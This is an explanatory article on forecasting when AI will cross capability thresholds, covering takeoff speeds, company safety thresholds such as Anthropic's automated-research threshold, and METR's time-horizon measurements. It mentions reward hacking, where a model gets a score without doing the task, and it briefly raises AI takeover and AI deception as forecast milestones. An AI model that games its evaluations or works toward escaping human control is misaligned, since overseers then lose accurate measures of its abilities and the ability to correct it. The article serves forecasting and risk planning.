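# Forecasting when AI will cross transformative capability thresholds, and planning for very fast takeoff

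## What the forecasts are about

AI capability forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI systems will gain new abilities and how fast they will improve after that. Forecasters in this young field survey experts, run prediction markets, model the supply of computing power, and extend measured trends. Governments and AI companies can use the results to judge how long they have to prepare. Much of the concern is about AI's ability to do AI research, carry out cyber operations, run infrastructure such as power grids, and exercise strategic judgement.

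Forecasters try to predict when AI will reach a *capability threshold*, a stated level of performance. "AI gets very good at programming" is too vague to be a threshold, because nobody could say afterwards in which month it happened. A more usable one is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a far higher threshold. Most people place artificial general intelligence (AGI) somewhere between the two, but the term has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use and settles on defining AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work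 at or above human level.

Even when forecasters agree on the level of capability, they may be predicting different events. A system may first exist inside the company that built it, later be widely used, and later still change productivity or the balance of military power. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

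### Timelines

In everyday talk a timeline is a single year. In forecasting it is a probability distribution over the date at which a threshold is crossed, and the shape of that distribution matters a good deal. Here is an invented forecaster's timeline for the Automated Coder:

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
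| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 78% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, the *mode*, is 2028. The *median*, the point by which the running total of probability reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The *tail* is the long stretch of late dates, and this forecaster gives a 22% chance that the threshold is crossed after 2035 or never. Timelines tend to have a long tail because a threshold cannot be crossed earlier than today but could be delayed by decades if current methods stop yielding progress. An average can't be calculated here because "never" has no date.

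A forecaster can accurately summarize the same belief as "most likely 2028" (the mode) or "even odds by 2030" (the median). A reader who takes these for the views of two different people will wrongly think they disagree. Similarly, a forecaster who quotes a mode one year and a median the next will seem to have changed their mind.

### Takeoff

A timeline for one threshold doesn't cover what happens after it. *Takeoff* is the period from an early threshold, such as automated coding, to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less.

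Suppose Mara and Felix both accept the timeline in the table, so they agree on when the Automated Coder will arrive. Mara thinks that once AI does all the coding at a leading company, research will speed up so much that superintelligence follows within six months. Felix thinks the company will then have to wait for chips and slow experiments, and that superintelligence will take another ten years. They therefore largely disagree about what a government should do in 2028. Mara wants nearly all the preparation finished before the threshold, because six months is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law. Felix thinks the government can wait to see what the first automated coders do and respond to that. A third person could share Mara's view of takeoff but not expect the Automated Coder before 2040.

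### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Writing in this field takes three forms that readers often confuse. A forecast assigns probabilities, and people can score it once the outcome is known. A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to show how each step leads to the next. A plan sets out what somebody will do.

A scenario as a whole is nearly always improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the full sequence is about 35%, and real scenarios have many more steps. Sarma and colleagues report that defenders value scenarios because critics have to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics answer that a string of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, because scenarios are useful for finding the weak step but not for estimating a date. For example, someone who set a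 story in 2028, the most likely single year in the table, would still give a 70% chance to a later arrival.

Planning depends on how serious an event's consequences would be, as well as how likely it is. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability because the consequences would be so large. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. They also note that two officials who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently because their options and tolerance for risk differ. A plan might focus mainly on a very fast takeoff even if the forecast probability is only 10%.

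### Where the methods came from

The idea of a runaway takeoff dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". For decades afterwards, most attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive relied on hardware trends. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, for example, extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the human brain.

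Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* framed the intelligence explosion in terms of its speed. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* lists his three cases for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, each of which leaves people a different amount of time to respond: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is a misleading word for this, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, so the great changes should begin before the most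 powerful systems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of this view, thought that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else in a short time. Neither was certain, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. If the leap happens inside a laboratory before the company sells anything, a takeoff can be under way by Bostrom's definition while economic growth remains unchanged.

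In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned the hardware argument into a probabilistic forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using biological reference points ("anchors") such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and then projected when somebody could afford that much. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Cotra spread the probability over several anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The median was around 2050, but the distribution was wide. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Cotra's report, says the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. By 2022 Cotra's own median had moved to about 2040. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges the premises impressively correct but the conclusion about twenty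 years too late, which shows how much a forecast with a sound structure can still depend on one or two inputs.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's method from forecasting when transformative AI will arrive to forecasting how long takeoff will last. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily automate 100%, which is roughly where Bostrom starts measuring. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. This distribution is also skewed, with a longer tail above the median. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow less than a year after AI reached the 100% threshold.

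Timeline and takeoff are separate questions, but the answers may be linked. In runs of Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be faster if AGI is easier to build. The capability gap to cross is smaller, and developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they can increase that share quickly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. Nobody has settled this disagreement, which is a reason to ask a forecaster for both answers together.

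Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that larger training runs and better algorithms would produce AGI between 2027 and 2030, and it brought the subject to a wider audience. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows one path from the systems of that time through automated AI research. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the defence publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

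### The feedback loop

One mechanism drives the short takeoffs in this history. AI does AI research, which produces better AI, and no machine has to rewrite itself. Researchers at an AI company think of a change to a training method, write the code, run an experiment on the company's chips, read the results and use what works in the next model. Once models can do part of this work, the company gets through more ideas in a month, so the next model is better than it would otherwise have been. That model can take over more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner.

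In Davidson's model, with best-guess inputs, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% if progress depends on human investment alone. That falls to about 5 years if AI also automates part of the research and of the wider economy.

It is harder to predict whether the loop will keep accelerating. Bostrom modeled the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Automated researchers increase the effort, but the difficulty also rises as the easy discoveries are used up, so the loop accelerates only if effort grows faster than difficulty. Some steps may not speed up much, because even a laboratory with a million tireless programmers has to wait for its chips to finish an experiment. People who give these limits great weight think that a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research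 from superintelligence. Their critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around the bottlenecks.

Evidence that AI is doing more of the work does not distinguish between them. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, describes a paper in which 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn of an intelligence explosion that would compress years of progress into months. At Anthropic, AI wrote a single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with humans only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These measures can diverge because a company can have AI write most of its code well before it hands over whole tasks. Both measure inputs to research, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, more automation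 might simply be needed to keep progress at its present pace.

### From AI research to other domains

Forecasters often use this loop to date thresholds in cyber operations, infrastructure and strategy. Superintelligence is by definition better than the best humans at breaking into networks, managing a power grid and advising a general. A forecaster can therefore add the length of takeoff to the date of the Automated Coder to get a date by which AI should have crossed all the other cognitive thresholds. This method is attractive where a domain has few measurements of its own. It also explains why the thresholds fall close together in fast-takeoff scenarios. If takeoff lasts six months, AI crosses all the remaining thresholds within those six months.

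The sum gives at best a latest date, and capabilities in a particular domain can arrive earlier. Sarma and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, may appear in systems well short of general intelligence. A defender who waited for signs of automated AI research before worrying about automated attacks could be years late.

A forecast that extrapolates from AI's skill at AI research can be too early. AI ability is uneven, and that skill may carry over poorly to work with different feedback. A training experiment produces a measurable result in hours or days, whereas a strategic decision may take years to show its quality, and nobody can observe how the alternative would have turned out. In infrastructure, deployment also lags behind ability. An AI that could run a power grid in simulation would still need sensors, equipment, regulators' approval and an operator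 willing to hand over control. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than rebuilding a control room.

Davidson's model can estimate when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, or when it could add ten trillion dollars a year to world output. Davidson acknowledged that the model cannot directly estimate when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, but thought it plausible that such milestones would accompany those it can estimate.

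## Defining a threshold so that its date can be checked

A forecast can be checked only if it describes an event that two people who disagree about AI would still agree had or hadn't happened. "AI will exceed humans at hacking by 2028" fails this test because it doesn't specify which humans. It could mean most people, who can't hack at all and whom AI passed years ago, or the best team a government can assemble. Choices like this can move a date by decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

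### What a definition has to settle

A threshold that compares AI with people needs to specify which people and what tools they have. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic separated AI that could fully automate entry-level research from AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of capabilities, and a model might do the first long before the second. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, is more exact about weapons. One threshold there concerns AI that can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes define "a small number" as something like hundreds and make the comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. The 2023 baseline matters because experts now use AI themselves, so unless their tools are specified, "better than an expert" gets harder to reach every year.

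The choice of tasks can decide whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold, because AI ability is so uneven. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

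The right success rate depends on the consequences of a failure. An attacker whose AI breaks into a network half the time can try again, and five independent attempts give a 97% chance of getting in at least once. A grid operator can't rely on retrying, and an AI that makes each switching decision correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 100 of them without a mistake.

The definition also needs limits on price and speed, because an AI that does a researcher's job for twenty times the salary won't change how a company works. It should also specify the setting, such as internal use or public release. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic published its own assessment of the model, so a date based on public release would be late by at least that much. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the threshold has been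 crossed. The company knows most but has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders usually see only what the company shows them.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a ladder of thresholds, and four of them recur throughout this subject.

| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
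| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project quantifies "much better" in its definition of superintelligence. The gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This is easy to apply in chess, which has a rating scale. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, the AI must reach 3,550. Law and diplomacy have no such scale, so there the requirement mostly means that narrowly beating the best human isn't enough.

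AC and SAR use a different kind of comparison. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team with no AI. This "fire the humans" test avoids arguments about which tasks count. An AI that writes superb code but chooses useless experiments fails it, because the company would get less research done than with the human team. The test also accounts for cost, speed and reliability, because the company is comparing everything it would get from each arrangement.

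The test is easy to misread, though. Imagine a company that would finish 100 software projects a year with human engineers and no AI, 150 with AI and no engineers, and 400 with both. It has an Automated Coder, because AI alone would finish more projects than the engineers alone. But the company would finish 250 fewer projects a year without its engineers, so it keeps them all, and an outsider watching for layoffs sees none. The AI Futures Project has also described an Automated Coder as able to replace a project's entire coding staff. If that means the engineers no longer add anything, this company is far from having one, so two forecasters can use the same term and disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

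No company has to make this choice, so the two numbers it depends on are guesses. The figure for humans without AI gets harder to estimate as engineers lose practice at working without it. Surveying staff is easy but unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. A company could instead give some projects to AI alone and others to people alone, but for SAR it would have to recruit the world's best researchers for the second group and forbid them to use AI.

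A forecast's conditions also need defining. Lifland and colleagues predicted in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a company pauses training for two months and SAR arrives in early 2028, it's unclear whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

### Thresholds in company policy

Companies write thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions, and that purpose affects what the thresholds contain. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost.

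The other is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities in aggregate to improve at least twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

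Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Doubling researchers' productivity could therefore leave a company well short of the threshold.

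OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

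This is easier to test than a rate of progress, although "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. The date also depends on the standard of proof. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A company that acts when it can't rule out a capability will report an earlier date than one that waits for a demonstration, even if both are testing the same model.

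### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. It wrote in its 2 November filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 5 November METR estimated, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate. A day later Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared that estimate with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. (Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on biological anchors, now works at METR but took no part in the study.) Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic filed again on 10 November, this time stating that it had met the threshold,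 based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "observe or expect". If an expected doubling is enough, a company that is confident of doubling its pace next year has already crossed the threshold. "May imminently meet" then makes sense only if Anthropic did not yet expect the doubling, or was waiting to observe it. Cotra and Anthropic reached the same answer using different halves of the phrase. Cotra relied on progress that METR had measured, while Anthropic's determination explicitly did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

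"Double" is also less exact than it looks. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of that report that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Although 1.97 is less than 2, the measurement is so uncertain that the difference is a poor reason to be confident either way.

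The definition doesn't specify whose "aggregate capabilities" count. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The baseline is also open to dispute, because someone has to decide when AI's contributions to research became significant. Including AI-assisted months in the baseline raises it and makes a doubling harder to show. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends, which would be true even if the current trend were already twice the old one.

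The policy is most permissive about attribution, requiring only that AI's share of the doubling be plausibly substantial. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold if AI had to cause the entire doubling. Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording more naturally.

Formally, though, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is. A forecaster who asks "Will Anthropic cross its threshold by December?" should specify whether the question is about when the conditions are met or when Anthropic announces it, because the dates may be months apart. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the determination. Zinner adds that most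 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Including expectations in a safety policy makes sense, since a company that waits for benchmark trends to confirm an acceleration will act late. But including them also makes the date much harder to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

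### Capability, effect and point of no return

Even a precise capability threshold gives only one of the dates people care about. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until an AI system has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. A visible AI takeover would have a fourth date.

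These dates need not come in that order. Suppose a company trains a model in March that can disable power grids, thieves copy it in April, and the first blackout follows in September. The capability dates from March and the effect from September, but the chance to prevent the theft ended in April. The order could be different for an AI that runs a grid. It might pass every simulator test in 2028 and take over a real control room in 2031, while the utility keeps enough trained staff to take back control until 2035.

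A point of no return is the hardest of these thresholds to score, because it depends on what people could still have done. Forecasters can instead predict the date of an observable event that would remove an option, such as the theft of a model or the closure of the last manual control room.

### Three template definitions

The definitions below apply these choices to one threshold in each domain. The numbers are illustrative. A forecaster could reasonably change them, but only before the test.

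| Choice | Cyber | Infrastructure | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Take full control of 20 unfamiliar simulated company networks with active defenders | Run a regional power grid in a utility's simulator for 30 days, including 20 unannounced faults | Advise on 100 current policy decisions and give probabilities for named events over the next year |
| Humans | Three professional attack teams, without AI | Three licensed control-room crews, without AI | Teams of five senior officials, without AI |
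| Success | Controls at least 16 networks, and more than any human team | Fewer customer-hours without power than every crew, in 9 of 10 trials | A panel prefers its advice in at least 65 cases, and its probabilities are more accurate |
| Cost and speed | $10,000 and two days per network | Real time, at no more than the crew's cost | Two days per decision, at no more than five times the team's cost |
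| Setting | Any model, released or not, with safeguards off | Any model, with no human approving its actions | Any model, with the same papers as the officials |
| Judge | An outside institute that keeps the networks secret | The grid regulator | Former officials who don't know who wrote the advice, then events |
| Date | Day of the last successful attack | Last day of the final trial | Day of the last submission, confirmed a year later |

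These are all capability thresholds. For a threshold based on deployment in infrastructure, a forecaster could ask when a utility with at least a million customers first lets AI run its real grid for 90 consecutive days without a human approving each action.

The strategic definition is the weakest. A merely persuasive AI could win over the panel, so the test also scores the AI's probabilities. But an AI can predict events well and still give bad advice.

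## Extending capability trends forward

The simplest way to forecast when AI will cross a threshold is to find a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily, decide what value corresponds to the threshold, and extend the trend to that value. Ordinary benchmarks work poorly for this because once models score 98% on an exam, it can't distinguish a model that is slightly too good for it from one that is far too good. METR instead measured tasks by the time a human expert needs for them, which has no upper limit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

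### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on each task. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI will get and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours rather than five, so one slow worker matters less. The tasks take from a few seconds to eight hours or more, and a program can score the results.

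The AI then attempts the same tasks, six times each under METR's current procedure. Staff check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, where a model gets the score without doing the task.

Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the success rate falls as the human time rises. METR describes that fall with a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can take this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

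Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means choosing the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, which imply a β of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a forty-hour one. It would be 90% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to nine seconds. The nine-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks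 could swing the result.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks near the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, so an engineer who already knew it might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

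### How fast the horizon doubles

The last step is to plot the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 METR paper that introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days. But it gives 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days), and 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time at about 3.6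 months.

Some of this speed-up comes from changes to METR's test tasks rather than from the models. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, and it probably is, but there is no fixed population of tasks that either set could fairly sample.

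Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. In METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. The best models thus crossed this easier range during the period with the fastest doubling times, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2023.

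The estimated slope also depends on few data points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. Starting instead from OpenAI's o3, which came out less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 121 minutes, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. METR fits its line to more than two models, but only a handful provide data on any recent change in speed.

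Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various allowances for uncertainty in those estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the timings could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

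### From a doubling time to a date

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the starting horizon. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait.

Forecasters often use a work month of 167 hours as the target. A reasonable starting point for 50% success is 16 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it described its measurements above that length as unreliable. For 80% success, the table below starts from Opus 4.6's 63 minutes in February 2026. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the table uses the same doubling times for both.

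| Success rate | Start | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.4 | 12 months (May 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| 80% | 63 minutes, February 2026 | 7.3 | 26 months (April 2028) | 51 months (May 2030) |

An older extrapolation, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, assumed that time horizons double every four months and projected a time horizon of one work month at the end of 2027. The dates in the table range from about seven months before that to more than two years after.

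To get from these dates to one for the Automated Coder, a forecaster still has to decide what horizon it would require, and at what success rate. The choice of success rate alone shifts the answer by about a year on the fast trend and two on the slow one. An AI that succeeds at half its month-long projects might be very valuable if someone can quickly tell which ones succeeded, but close to useless if checking takes as long as doing the work.

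The starting point is also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in early March, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

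That was a fair reading of the central estimate, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could have been no better than its predecessor, at the low end, or already past Cotra's 80th percentile for December, at the high end. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the uncertainty about how good the model was in March equals 13 months of progress.

The interval was so wide because too few tasks were hard enough. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are few failures to locate the curve with. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. Timing just two experts on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might be too easy for the latest models by the time it was finished.

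### Which curve to extend

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to choose the shape of the trend. METR's original paper compared several shapes and found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a *hyperbola*, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, in which growth levels off, because nothing in the data has slowed yet and tiny differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there won't be one.

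Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a second measure, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together from all the results. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that results from enough other models connect the benchmarks. As models outgrow the easy benchmarks, their scores depend more on the harder ones. The mathematics resembles METR's, except that the ECI estimates difficulty from how models perform rather than from how long people take.

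The price is that an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150, but nobody can say what job a model with a score of 170 could do. A gain from 130 to 140 needn't be the same amount of progress as one from 150 to 160, either, any more than ten IQ points always represent the same amount of intelligence. The ECI is therefore better for asking whether progress has changed speed than for dating a threshold. (METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic comes from the company's internal version, the AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).)

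Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, put that question to the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted them repeatedly to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the following six months. (The time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

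On all the measures except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and another for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several faster-than-linear curves fit about as well on each measure, and Epoch said it could not determine a growth rate.

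This matters because curves that fit past data about equally well can give vastly different forecasts. Suppose again that the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. On an exponential curve, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months. On a faster-than-exponential curve of the kind *AI 2027* used, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. After three doublings, the two curves are about a month apart, which is far too little to detect with error bars like those on Opus 4.6. After 36 months, the exponential curve has reached about eight years of human work and the other has reached infinity. Two people could therefore look at the same chart, and one could expect superintelligence in 2029 while the other expects a useful but limited AI engineer.

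Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it seems. Both draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where *reinforcement learning*, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, works best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies have not trained for, and it showed no acceleration. It is one benchmark with a short history, so it doesn't refute the others, but its result is what one would expect if the acceleration were partly confined to what companies train for.

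### What the tasks leave out

Companies have a commercial reason to score highly on well-known measures, and they can do so without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks of a few hours each strongly influenced the estimates for models of that period, and that public descriptions show what such tasks involve. Many are cybersecurity contests. Training models on similar contests would lengthen their time horizons and make them better at those contests, but not necessarily better at engineering.

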